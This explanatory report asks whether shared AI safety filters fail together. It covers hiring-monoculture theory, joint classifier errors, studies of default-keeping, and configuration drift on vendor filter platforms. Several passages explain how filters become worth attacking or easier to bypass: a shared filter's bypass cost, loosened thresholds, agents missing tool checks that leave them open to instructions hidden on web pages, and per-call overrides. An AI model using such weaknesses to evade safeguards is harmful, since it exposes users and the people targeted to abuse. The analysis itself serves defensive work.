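In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available. A firm can have its own recruiters make the list, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but gives the same list to any firm that uses it.

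If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiters would have judged the candidates afresh and might have caught a mistake in the algorithm's ranking. Losing that second opinion can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy.

To see why the firms would use the algorithm anyway, suppose its accuracy gradually rises from the recruiters' level. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiters, because an independent judgment helps it more than a tiny gain in accuracy. Eventually the two options become equally good for that firm, but it would do better still if both firms used recruiters, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore be better off at this point if neither used the algorithm. Yet once the algorithm improves slightly further, each firm does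 best by using it, whatever the other does.

The proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list must still be better on average than the second. The candidates a rival leaves behind must also be worse when the rival is more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that both conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors. In another standard model, sharing the algorithm does no harm. The losses in their numerical examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower, and in one with three firms, each firm's average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. They could also construct cases where the firms go from a gain to a loss.

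This result depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it doesn't carry over directly to filters. A hospital that blocks a harmful request doesn't prevent a bank from blocking it too. If every organisation replaced a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests with a shared one that misses 4%, the average number of misses would fall.

The presence of an attacker can create a similar trap, however. In the example of the 25 vendors, each filter costs $50,000 to bypass and isn't worth attacking. If one vendor improves its filter so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests and costs $60,000 to bypass, every organisation has a good reason to switch to it. If they all do, an attacker can spend $60,000 on a bypass and earn $1 million, so everyone is less safe than before.

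### Do the arguments for monoculture apply to filters?

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They too write mainly about hiring, and acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on how hiring works. Several of their arguments are much weaker when applied to filters.

Critics fear that if every firm uses the same hiring algorithm, a person whom it rejects will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, so the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that this would change if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold. Safety filters use fixed thresholds and have no quota to fill. Suppose a counsellor has a legitimate request that any one filter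 has a 5% chance of blocking. The chance that ten services will all refuse it is 5% if they share a filter and practically zero if their filters are unrelated.

Another objection is that a shared algorithm gives everyone the same target to trick. When firms use different algorithms, a trick that works on one usually doesn't help with the others, while becoming a better worker improves a candidate's results on all of them. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a candidate facing many algorithms might still do best to choose one firm and trick its algorithm. The same is true of an attacker who needs only one success. But the objection is stronger for filters than for hiring. A candidate who gives up on tricks can get better at the job, which is good for everyone, while someone with a harmful request has no honest way to get it past a filter.

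Hedden and Raghavan's most promising suggestion is to combine many algorithms into one that everybody shares. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent scores chose the best people. Firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worse.

A vendor could similarly combine the 25 filters and sell the combination to everyone. If it blocked every request that any of the 25 would block, and the costs of beating them added up, a bypass would cost $1.25 million, more than the $1 million it could earn. But if each filter wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate requests and their mistakes were unrelated, the combination would wrongly block about 22%. Averaging the filters' scores would avoid many of these false blocks, but an attacker might then need to fool only some of the filters. With either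 method, an outage or a bad update could still affect every customer.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect market forces to limit the harm. Some firms will stop using the popular algorithm because they can gain by finding good candidates it overlooks. They cite a result that if firms choose freely, the total benefit will be at least half of the best possible. An organisation can likewise gain by leaving a widely used filter for one with too few users to be worth attacking. But it has to know how many others use its current filter, which is difficult when other companies resell it. It also needs to bear the losses from a failure itself, or it has less reason to switch. If a chatbot helps someone defraud a stranger, the stranger bears most of the loss.

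Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely to discover which of two options was better, because one group's early bad luck didn't deter the others. Hiring forces some exploration, since firms can't all employ the same person, but filters don't. If every organisation blocks a harmless type of request, nobody sees what happens when it goes through, whereas a second filter that allowed it might reveal the mistake.

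Their most important point for filters is probably that different algorithms often make the same mistakes because companies train them on overlapping data. The models that favour diversity, including the 25-vendor example, generally assume that errors are independent.

### Why retraining may repeat the same mistakes

A vendor could still try giving each customer a separately trained version of its classifier. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows when this would help.

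Cohen and colleagues start with *k* classifiers, each accurate overall, and study their joint error, the event that all of them get the same input wrong. Suppose a classifier trained on randomly drawn examples has a probability *q* of getting a particular input wrong. If the vendor trains each version on a new, independent dataset, the probability that all *k* get it wrong is *qᵏ*, which is one in 100,000 when *q* is 10% and there are five versions. They asked how close a vendor could get to this with a single dataset.

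Some errors come from the training data. If one harmful request in 10,000 uses a particular kind of slang, and the vendor trains its classifier on 10,000 harmful requests chosen at random, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the slang. In that case, every version trained on that dataset may miss requests that use it.

Retraining can't fix this, because no version has any information about what is missing. A version could guess by blocking some unfamiliar text, but it can't block much and still be accurate overall. Cohen and colleagues constructed a case in which all the versions' guesses together would probably not include the right one. They proved that reducing the joint error to *γ* in such a case can require a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/*γ*). In the slang example, five times as much data would reduce the chance of missing the slang from 37% to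 about 0.7%.

This doesn't necessarily favor separate vendors. If five vendors each collected 10,000 requests, the chance that all five missed the slang would also be about 0.7%, but each vendor would have a 37% chance of missing it. If they pooled their data, each vendor's chance would fall to about 0.7%. Pooling is better here, assuming that a single example is enough to learn from and that the gap is due to bad luck. If all the data came from a source that never included the slang, collecting more wouldn't help, and a vendor with a different source would be valuable.

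Other errors come from randomness in training, such as a classifier's random initial weights. Even when a dataset contains everything the classifier needs, some training runs produce a classifier that gets a particular input wrong. Classifiers trained separately on the same data can therefore fail on different inputs.

Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on the joint error in this case. The limit holds if *q* is below one half and training is stable, meaning that a run with the same random numbers but a new dataset would usually give the same answer. If *ρ* is the highest probability that the answer would change, the chance that all *k* versions fail is at most (2*q* + √*ρ*)*ᵏ* for at least a fraction 1 − √*ρ* of datasets. For example, if *q* is 10% and *ρ* is 1%, five versions will all fail at most about 0.24% of the time for at least 90% of datasets. Making training this stable can take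 a great deal of data, so they generally recommend training a few versions on separate data instead.

Separate data may not keep filters from failing together if they start from the same pretrained model, a general-purpose model that vendors adapt for their own use. If there is a 5% chance that the pretrained model has a blind spot that every filter built on it inherits, the chance that all the filters have the blind spot is also 5%, whether there are two or a hundred. If two vendors started from independently trained models, each with the same 5% risk, the chance that both filters had the blind spot would be 0.25%.

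These proofs apply to yes-or-no classifiers trained on randomly chosen examples. They can't establish how many of a commercial filter's errors come from its data and how many from randomness in training. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random, so even if the versions rarely fail together on ordinary text, an attacker can search for the unusual inputs that get past all of them.

Testing known bypasses on several retrained versions of the filter could help separate the causes. If a bypass worked on every version trained on the same data, the vendor could repeat the test with data from another source, and then with another pretrained model, to find out which change stopped it.

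## Experiments and field records on whether people keep defaults

A gap in a vendor's default settings can affect a thousand organisations at once only if most of them have kept those settings. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people keep defaults, usually with individuals choosing things like insurance or electricity. There is less evidence about organisations, and it comes mainly from records of how customers set up their software.

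### How much a default changes choices

In a typical experiment, one group has to tick a box to get something, and another group gets it unless they tick a box to refuse. The default effect is the difference between the two groups' choices. The most famous example compares countries rather than experimental groups. The percentage of people who are organ donors is in the high nineties where they are donors unless they object, but only in the tens where they have to sign up.

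Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If people were choosing how much to donate, and the amounts followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.68 would mean that the average person in the opt-out group gave more than about 75% of the opt-in group.

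In the 38 of the 58 sets that involved yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. If 40% of people choose something when they have to ask for it, an effect of that size would raise the figure to 67%.

Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive, 10 were too small to distinguish from zero, and 2 were negative. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Results can also vary widely when the same experiment is run on different people. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that worked in 10 of 11 groups of participants, but with *d* ranging from about 0.2 to 0.9. The paper also describes a default that backfired. Patients who received a ready-made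 colonoscopy appointment in the post were less likely to attend than patients who had to book their own.

The default effect is the increase in the share of people who have a setting when it becomes the default, which is different from the total share who keep it. Suppose 70% of one vendor's customers would choose medium strength anyway, and making it the default raises this to 97%. At another vendor, the default raises the share from 10% to 37%. The effect is 27 points in both cases, but nearly all of the first vendor's customers have the same setting, while most of the second's don't. The risk of simultaneous failure depends on how many customers share a setting, whatever their reasons, and the default effect shows how much a vendor could change that number by choosing a different default.

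### Why people keep them

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, which researchers call endorsement. And a default can become the reference point for judging the alternatives, so giving it up feels like a loss. Researchers call this endowment.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each default in their collection drew on each reason for keeping a default. Defaults had larger effects when they looked more like recommendations and when people were more likely to see them as the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against it because few of the experiments made a default hard to leave. Real institutions sometimes do make it hard. For example, Chile used to let people opt out of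 organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The ratings were also subjective, and the result for the status quo became less certain when the team used a different statistical method.

Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other choices, and smaller effects on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold stronger views about the environment than about what they buy, but the researchers had no data on how strong people's preferences were.

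The effect of defaults also seems to depend on how much time people have to decide. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) ran four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and combined the results with four pilot studies. Defaults made people clearly more likely to make the desired choice when they had to decide quickly, but had little or no effect when they had longer. A developer who needs a chatbot running by Friday may therefore be more likely to accept a filter's default settings than a hospital committee that spends months reviewing them.

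### The dispute over publication bias

Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked, so an average of published results can be too high. In 2022 this problem, known as publication bias, led to an argument about nudges, which are methods such as defaults and reminders that steer people's choices without restricting them.

Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of *d* = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by averaging over several models of publication bias and got a corrected average of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they named defaults as an exception to their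 pessimism about nudges, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

| Results combined | Average *d* as published | Average *d* after correction | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | Maier and colleagues |
| All nudges | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 | Szaszi and colleagues |
| Nudges that change how options are arranged, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | Maier and colleagues |
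| Defaults only | 0.68 | 0.80 | Jachimowicz and colleagues |

The corrected figure of 0.12 for the group that includes defaults is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.43. The data were about equally likely with or without an average effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one.

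There is some reason to think that publication bias is less of a problem for studies of defaults than for studies of nudges in general. Szaszi and colleagues corrected for it in nudges using trim and fill, which estimates what missing studies would have found from gaps in the pattern of results. This cut the average effect to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues used the same method on defaults alone, it suggested that eight studies with larger effects than average were missing, which would raise the average. But trim and fill is a rough tool, and Jachimowicz and colleagues advised caution because their results varied so much.

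Data Colada's blog post *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) suggests that researchers may not bother to run or publish more studies showing large default effects, because everyone already knows that defaults work.

Their main complaint was that an average over all nudges means very little. The largest effect on food choices in the collection came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta after it served bigger portions. They also doubted the corrections that led Maier and colleagues to estimate that nudges about money have no effect. This category included both an experiment with a default type of car insurance and one that reminded borrowers of a promise to repay, and it would be surprising if the two had exactly the same effect.

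Maier and colleagues conceded part of this in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, writing that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title, since some nudges might well work. But they defended the average as a guide to what a policymaker should expect from a nudge picked at random. They estimated that only 21.5% of the effects were larger than 0.3 after correction.

In 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* challenged an assumption behind the corrected averages. About 91% of the published effects are positive. The corrections assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if the curve is centred near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire. Hardly any such results appear in print, which the models treat as evidence that researchers hid them. Another possible explanation is that few nudges backfire, most do very little,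 and some do a lot. The published data can't show which explanation is right. A method that doesn't assume a bell curve gave an average of 0.37 for positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. The analysis covers all nudges, with no separate figure for defaults.

Evidence that doesn't rely on statistical corrections also suggests that the published effects of nudges are exaggerated. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two American nudge units, teams that test nudges on a large scale. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, the 126 trials covered 23 million people and raised the share who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues report an average *d* of 0.23 for preregistered studies, about half the published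 figure for nudges in general.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found something similar for efforts to change environmental behaviour. Their corrected average effect was zero, but nudges were among the few types of intervention that may have kept some effect. The estimate for nudges fell from 0.35 to 0.17, and with only 11 results, the true effect could be zero.

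This dispute has weakened the case for defaults less than the case for most other nudges. Few of the critics deny that defaults often work, and the disagreement is mainly about how large the typical effect is. For a yes-or-no choice on which people are evenly split, a *d* of 0.12 means a difference of about 6 percentage points and a *d* of 0.68 means about 33. The true average effect of defaults could be anywhere in that range, and the effect of any particular default could fall outside it.

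### Microsoft's sign-in defaults

The experiments tested individuals, often in a single sitting. A company that rents an AI filter may involve several people in the decision and can revise it later. Records from Microsoft's sign-in service are closer to this situation because its customers are organisations.

Microsoft had long offered multifactor authentication, which asks people for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone. When Microsoft first made it available to all its business customers, fewer than 2% of monthly users used it, according to Miller (2025) in *Security Defaults Prepare for Conditional Access*. In October 2019, Microsoft began turning it on for new customers as part of a package called security defaults.

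By May 2022 the package protected more than 30 million organisations. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022), Microsoft's director of identity security at the time, reported that most of them left it on, while others added stricter rules of their own. He gave no figure for "most". The change from under 2% can't be compared directly with the seemingly much smaller 27-point difference in the experiments, because one number counts people and the other counts organisations. Attitudes to multifactor authentication may also have changed in the meantime.

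The older customers may be even better evidence of inertia. In 2022 Microsoft began extending the package to organisations that had joined before October 2019 and hadn't changed any security settings since. Weinert expected this to protect another 60 million accounts. These organisations had kept a weak default for at least two and a half years. Some may have been happy with it, but Weinert thought many didn't know the alternatives existed.

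Weinert also reported that organisations with security defaults suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. The comparison wasn't controlled, because Microsoft didn't assign the package at random. The organisations that had it were mostly new customers, which probably had fewer forgotten accounts and less outdated software. Organisations that relied on old programs that can't handle multifactor authentication had a good reason to turn the package off, which would remove their weaknesses from the group's results. The comparison group also combined customers with no protection, customers with stricter rules, and the 30 million organisations with security defaults.

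Organisation size could also matter, because Weinert doesn't say whether the 80% refers to accounts or to organisations. If every account has a 1% chance of being hacked, an organisation with 10 accounts has about a 10% chance of at least one break-in, while an organisation with 1,000 accounts is almost certain to have one. If the 80% refers to organisations, a group of small ones would look much safer even if the package did nothing.

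Multifactor authentication very likely prevents break-ins, but Weinert's figure that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked it is weaker evidence than it seems. If 98% of all accounts lacked it, about 98% of hacked accounts would lack it even if it were useless. To measure the benefit of the default itself, Microsoft would have had to turn the package on for a random half of its new customers and compare the number of break-ins in the two halves.

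### Settings that almost nobody changes

Most business software has hundreds of settings. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015), Xu, Jin and colleagues examined which of them people change. They mainly studied a commercial storage system with 412 settings. The manufacturer's support service had recorded the settings of every customer on one version, many thousands in all, and Xu and colleagues used the latest record for each. They then checked the results against 168 setups of Apache, which runs websites, and 260 of the database program MySQL.

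| | Storage system | Apache | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings studied | 412 | 90 | 221 |
| Changed by more than half of users | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Changed by fewer than 1% of users | 54.1% | 31.1% | 49.8% |
| Changed by nobody | 23.3% | 23.3% | 33.0% |

The storage data are the most reliable, because they include every customer on that version. The Apache and MySQL files came from online forums and mailing lists, where people often post because something has gone wrong. Most of these users were professional administrators, who should be more willing to change settings than the average person.

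Nearly every customer did change some of the storage system's settings. More than 90% changed each of ten settings, and many of those changes supplied information that the manufacturer couldn't have known in advance. A customer can therefore customise a product and still share the great majority of its settings with other customers.

Even customers who changed a setting often chose the same values as each other. Nearly half of the storage system's numerical settings had at most five different values among all the customers who had changed them. Xu and colleagues suggest this is partly because people copy templates from each other. If the same is true of AI filters, counting the organisations that have changed the default would exaggerate how much their settings differ.

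To see whether people keep defaults simply because the defaults are good, Xu and colleagues looked at 620 configuration problems that users had reported. Among problems caused by a wrong setting that they could identify, the user had wrongly kept the default in 45% of cases for the storage system, 53% for MySQL, 30% for the data-processing program Hadoop and 18% for Apache. Some Hadoop users lost data because the default stored it in a temporary folder, which the computer emptied when it restarted. Most of the settings that users had wrongly left at the default were not obscure. More than 5% of users had changed each one, so other people had noticed that the default didn't suit them.

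People were more likely to change settings whose effects they could see, such as whether backups were on, than settings that controlled the software's internal workings. Xu and colleagues think most administrators don't know enough about the internals to risk changing those settings, especially on a system a business depends on.

### Do AI filters follow the same pattern?

None of these studies measured how many organisations keep the default configuration of an AI filter. Many probably do, judging by the experiments and software records, but AI filters differ from storage systems and sign-in pages in ways that could raise or lower the number.

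An AI filter has far fewer settings than a storage system, and their names are easier to understand. An administrator who would never change the size of a database's internal memory blocks might raise the violence filter from medium to high. These differences are a reason to expect more changes than Xu and colleagues found.

Some of a filter's mistakes are easy to notice. If a hospital's filter blocks a doctor's notes about an assault, the doctor will complain and someone will probably adjust the violence setting. Bypasses are harder to notice, so organisations would tend to correct a default that is too strict and keep one that is too loose. Different organisations' filters would therefore stay alike mainly where the defaults cause no complaints.

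Customers probably give more weight to a vendor's apparent recommendation for AI filters than for most software, because few can judge for themselves how well a classifier works. A small charity may assume that Microsoft chose medium severity for good reasons. Developers could also take Google's decision to leave its adjustable Gemini filters off as a recommendation, since Google explains it by citing the safety of the models. Organisations kept Microsoft's weak default for sign-in settings as well as its strong one. If developers treat filters the same way, many will also keep a default that leaves the filter off.

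Large organisations in regulated industries are probably the least likely to accept a default without thinking about it. A bank may have a risk committee, lawyers and a security team examine the filter before customers can use the chatbot. White et al.'s results suggest that defaults lose much of their influence when people take their time, though the study tested individuals rather than committees. Shared defaults may therefore be most common among small organisations.

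The share of organisations that keep a default has a large effect on how often any two of them have the same settings. The chance that two of a vendor's customers picked at random both have the default is 81% if 90% of customers keep it, and 25% if half do. Customers who change the default may still end up with the same settings as each other.

Vendors could replace these guesses with measurements, because a hosted filter needs each customer's settings to apply them. A vendor could publish the share of customers who have changed nothing and the share of traffic they account for, since a few large customers may send most of the requests. It could also randomly assign some new customers to start at medium strength and others at high, then check a year later how many in each group had changed the setting. Comparing the two groups would show how much the default itself influences customers' settings.

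## How customised settings drift from the default

Organisations that change a filter's settings often keep changing them. A hospital might approve its settings before a chatbot launches, raise one threshold after a complaint, and switch off a check for a new department a few months later. Engineers call this gradual move away from the approved settings "configuration drift".

Some kinds of drift make organisations' filters less alike, so that a bypass that works at one organisation would fail at the next. But the most natural change, loosening a filter that blocks too much, leaves every old bypass working and adds new ones.

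### Fixes and exceptions that outlast their purpose

Most research on drift concerns cloud computing, where companies often describe the servers they want in a file, and a program builds them from it. *RIVA* (2026), a paper about detecting drift with AI agents, describes how the servers can come to differ from the file. Sometimes a bug creates a server with the wrong attributes without producing an error, and sometimes somebody later changes a server directly instead of editing the file.

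*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports several reasons, gathered in interviews at a major cloud provider, why engineers change settings by hand instead of editing the file that defines them. In an emergency, a manual fix is quicker. Engineers tuning a system want to try many settings without writing code for each, and those hunting a bug switch on extra logging. Drift begins when nobody copies the change back into the file. The next time the program that applies the file runs, it restores the settings described there and may undo a change that people have come to rely on.

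The same could easily happen to an AI filter. Suppose the hospital's filter starts blocking nurses' notes about assaults one night, and the engineer on duty raises the violence threshold from medium to high. If nobody records the change, it might stay for years, or the next software release might undo it and the filter would block the notes again.

The closest record of old exceptions comes from email filters, where, as with AI filters, a vendor runs the classifier and customers can overrule it. In *Mastering Configuration in Defender for Office 365*, a Microsoft blog series, Saini (2021) estimated that badly configured customer policies, many of them old, let 20% of phishing emails reach inboxes. One European organisation let 198 domains bypass the filters, and a company in Asia had exempted more than 50,000 web addresses already known to be used for phishing. Some customers had kept their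 rules through successive versions of Microsoft's email software since 2010 or earlier, when a loose rule was likely to let in nothing worse than spam.

Saini doesn't explain how Microsoft arrived at the 20%, and the blog promoted Microsoft's tools for fixing the problem. Still, Microsoft could see both its classifier's results and the customers' rules, so it was in a good position to estimate it.

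These exceptions probably made customers' failures less alike, since an attacker who sends mail from one of the 198 domains gains nothing at a company that never exempted that domain. But they did so only by adding failures, and an email that fooled Microsoft's classifier could still reach every customer that relied on it.

### Old versions

An organisation can also drift from the default by keeping an older model after the vendor releases a new one. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, Google doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released, though it may change the filter for future models. A bank that keeps using an older Gemini model therefore keeps that model's filter, even if newer models have a different one.

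The same safety settings can produce very different results in different versions of a model. In *Safety Settings not being applied correctly when using the gemini-1.5-pro-002 model*, a post on a Google forum, the developer ChrisMICDUP described setting every category to block only content with a high probability of being unsafe. With the previous version, 001, the filter stopped a message that contained obscenities and a threat to kill, but with version 002 the same code and message produced ratings of low or negligible. A reply suggested that the filter had probably changed along with the model.

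This evidence comes from one developer and a handful of messages, which is too little to show which version was better overall. It suggests that two organisations with identical settings can have filters that behave quite differently.

A Bedrock customer who pins a numbered version of a guardrail freezes its settings, but AWS keeps updating the classifiers behind them. An old version therefore combines out-of-date settings with the current classifiers' blind spots. An old model on Google's service, by contrast, may have different blind spots from its successor, including some that Google has since fixed.

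### Filters that replace other filters

On Microsoft Foundry, an agent inherits its model's filter by default. If a developer assigns the agent its own filter, that filter "fully overrides" the model's, according to Microsoft.

Suppose a bank adds a check for indirect attacks to its model's filter. A developer later builds an agent on that model and creates a separate filter for the agent to set a stricter threshold for violence. The form for new filters opens with the default controls, which don't include the check for indirect attacks. Unless the developer adds the check, the agent runs without it, even though the model's filter still includes it.

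In an example from Microsoft, an agent's filter checks users' questions and the final answers for violence, but not what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool sends back, because it has no violence controls for tools. Someone who looked only at the input threshold would think the agent was well protected.

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a developer can also override a deployment's filter configuration for a single call by naming a different one in the request. An administrator who inspected the deployment's settings wouldn't see this override.

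Bedrock's strictest-control rule is safer in this respect, because a developer who adds a guardrail can't remove a check that an administrator imposed.

People can also loosen a filter by misreading its settings. In one table, Microsoft labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive", but according to the descriptions beside those labels, low flags the most content. An administrator who wanted the strictest filter and trusted the labels would choose high, which flags the least content.

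### When the vendor changes the default

Sometimes a filter changes even though the customer hasn't touched its settings. On 24 September 2024, Google released two new models, Gemini-1.5-Pro-002 and Gemini-1.5-Flash-002, and stopped applying its adjustable filters to them by default. The older default blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced the change and said that developers could decide which configuration suited them best.

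Google was slow to update its documentation, and in March 2025 *Understand and use safety settings* still gave the older default. In November 2025, Google's developer guide gave the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for most others. By October 2026 the default had become "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google Cloud also lists "Off" as the default for these models, but elsewhere on the same page it gives the default as blocking at medium and above. A developer who read only that part could easily believe that a filter was running when it wasn't.

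Neither "Block none" nor "Off" blocks anything, but on Google Cloud "Block none" still returns the classifier's scores, which a customer could use to find harmful answers afterwards. "Off" returns no scores, so the customer has less chance of noticing what the filter would have caught.

Suppose a school built a homework helper on Gemini in early 2024 and never set a filter threshold. When the school moved to a newer Gemini model, its filter would have stopped blocking because the default had changed. A bank that had written the old threshold into its own code would have kept its filter. Customers who rely on a default may therefore be more exposed to a vendor's decisions than customers who set the same threshold explicitly.

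Google tied the change to new models, so customers lost the filter when they upgraded rather than all on the same day. This gave careful customers time to test the new model before upgrading. It also means two customers who both kept the default may have quite different protection.

The same level can mean different things even within one vendor's products. In the Google Cloud console, "Block few" stops content with a high probability of being harmful. The equivalent setting in the API normally also stops content with a high severity score. A team that tests a chatbot in the console and then launches it through the API could therefore have a stricter filter than the one it tested.

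### Why a looser threshold adds no diversity

When an organisation loosens its filter by raising the threshold from *t* to *t*′, the filter still lets through every input graded below *t*, and now also those graded between *t* and *t*′.

Suppose a classifier grades 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 legitimate ones on Microsoft's severity scale, with these made-up results:

| Threshold | Harmful requests that pass | Legitimate requests blocked |
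|---|---|---|
| Low (tightened) | 30 | 2,350 |
| Medium (default) | 80 | 350 |
| High (loosened) | 380 | 50 |

The 80 harmful requests that pass the default are all among the 380 that pass the looser filter. An attacker who has found a bypass for the default can use it unchanged against every organisation that has loosened the threshold.

In this example, tightening the filter from the default to the low threshold stops 50 of the 80 harmful requests that passed the default, but it also blocks 2,000 more legitimate requests, or 40 for each harmful request it stops. A bank might accept this trade-off for an agent that can move money, but a hospital whose staff write about injuries all day probably wouldn't. The remaining 30 harmful requests pass at every threshold because the classifier rates them as safe.

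The argument also applies when organisations loosen different categories. If a hospital loosens its violence filter and a newspaper loosens its hate filter, some new bypasses will work at only one of them. But both organisations' filters still let through everything the default does, so they differ only in the failures added by loosening.

The result depends on the organisations using the same classifier and on the classifier giving the same text the same rating each time. ChrisMICDUP reported that ratings for the same phrase varied between attempts, possibly because the filter was rating the model's replies as well as the messages. When ratings vary, a bypass that scores close to the threshold may work at one organisation and fail at another by chance. This variation offers only weak protection, since an attacker can try again.

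Microsoft limits how far customers can loosen these filters. Any customer can choose among the three severity thresholds, but only those with Microsoft's approval can turn off the filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Customers can turn off the checks for jailbreaks and copyrighted material without approval.

### Forty deployments after a year

Suppose 40 deployments start with the same classifier and default settings, and the agents among them also start with checks on their tools. A year later, the settings of 18 deployments have drifted from the default.

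| Deployments | State after a year | Does an input that passes the default also pass here? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Unchanged | Yes |
| 10 | Looser threshold | Yes |
| 5 | Agents with new filters that keep the same input threshold but lack tool checks | Yes |
| 3 | Older classifier | Unknown without a test |

A harmful request that passes the default filter will also pass in 37 of the 40 deployments. The other 3 use the older classifier, which might stop the request, and the only way to find out is to try it on them. The models behind the filters may still refuse to answer.

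Only 55% of the deployments still have unchanged settings, but the bypass works in at least 92.5% of all deployments. If we pick two deployments at random, the chance that both are unchanged is about 30%, while the chance that both let the bypass through is at least 85%. The number of customers who have changed something is therefore a poor measure of diversity.

Drift has also created failures that the default didn't have. Harmful requests scored between the old threshold and the new one now pass the filters in the 10 loosened deployments. The 5 agents no longer check what their tools return, so an attacker can hide instructions on a web page the agents read without having to get past a filter.

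Loosening helps more against false blocks. If a bad update made the current classifier grade some harmless text as medium severity, the 22 unchanged deployments and the 5 agents would block it, but the 10 loosened deployments would let it through. If the classifier graded the text as high severity, all 37 would block it. The 3 deployments with the older classifier would avoid the bad update, but they would also miss any improvements from later updates.

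If some of the deployments had tightened their thresholds instead, they would need testing along with the other 3. An organisation could do this by keeping a list of known bypasses and trying them on each deployment after a change. It would learn more this way than from a list of settings.

### How often people correct bad settings

There is little direct evidence on how AI filter settings drift. The closest studies cover other cloud software, and they generally count settings that a checking tool flags as risky, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

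*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) compares early and stable versions of 73 projects, with 664 configuration files, whose basic structure stayed the same. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines, and people often install those programs from shared packages of settings called Helm charts. The researchers ran three checking tools on both versions of each project.

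The tools found 336 misconfigurations in the early versions. By the stable versions, developers had corrected 72 of them, or 21%, and introduced 21 new ones. How many they corrected depended a great deal on the kind of problem:

| Kind of problem | Share corrected by the stable version |
|---|---|
| Computing resources and health checks | 55% |
| File storage | 43% |
| Software images and network security | 24% |
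| Encryption and permissions | 17% |
| Access and privileges | 16% |

Ghorab and colleagues conclude that developers put reliability ahead of security. Somebody has to fix a program that crashes when it runs out of memory, but a program with too many privileges works normally until an attacker finds it. AI filters probably have the same problem, since a missing check on an agent's tools causes no trouble in normal use.

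The study also shows how a shared starting point can spread mistakes, since anyone who installed one of the stable charts unchanged would have received any misconfigurations left in it. The tools flag minor problems as well, so the low correction rates don't mean that four out of five projects were insecure. In a separate collection of 10,000 files, the tools found 14,375 distinct misconfigurations, 60% of them low severity and only 1.5% high severity.

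Such totals depend heavily on the tools' rules. An earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, which Ghorab and colleagues summarise, found 1,051 misconfigurations in 2,039 files. That is about 0.5 per file, compared with nearly 1.5 per file in the newer collection. Neither figure should be used to estimate how many AI filters have bad settings.

Estimates of how often drift happens are weaker still. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, cites an industry report in which Firefly states that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week. Firefly sells tools for managing drift, and its figure could include harmless changes, such as a new label on a server. Yang and colleagues tested their own tool on 372 cases of drift, but they created the cases themselves, so the test doesn't show how common drift is.

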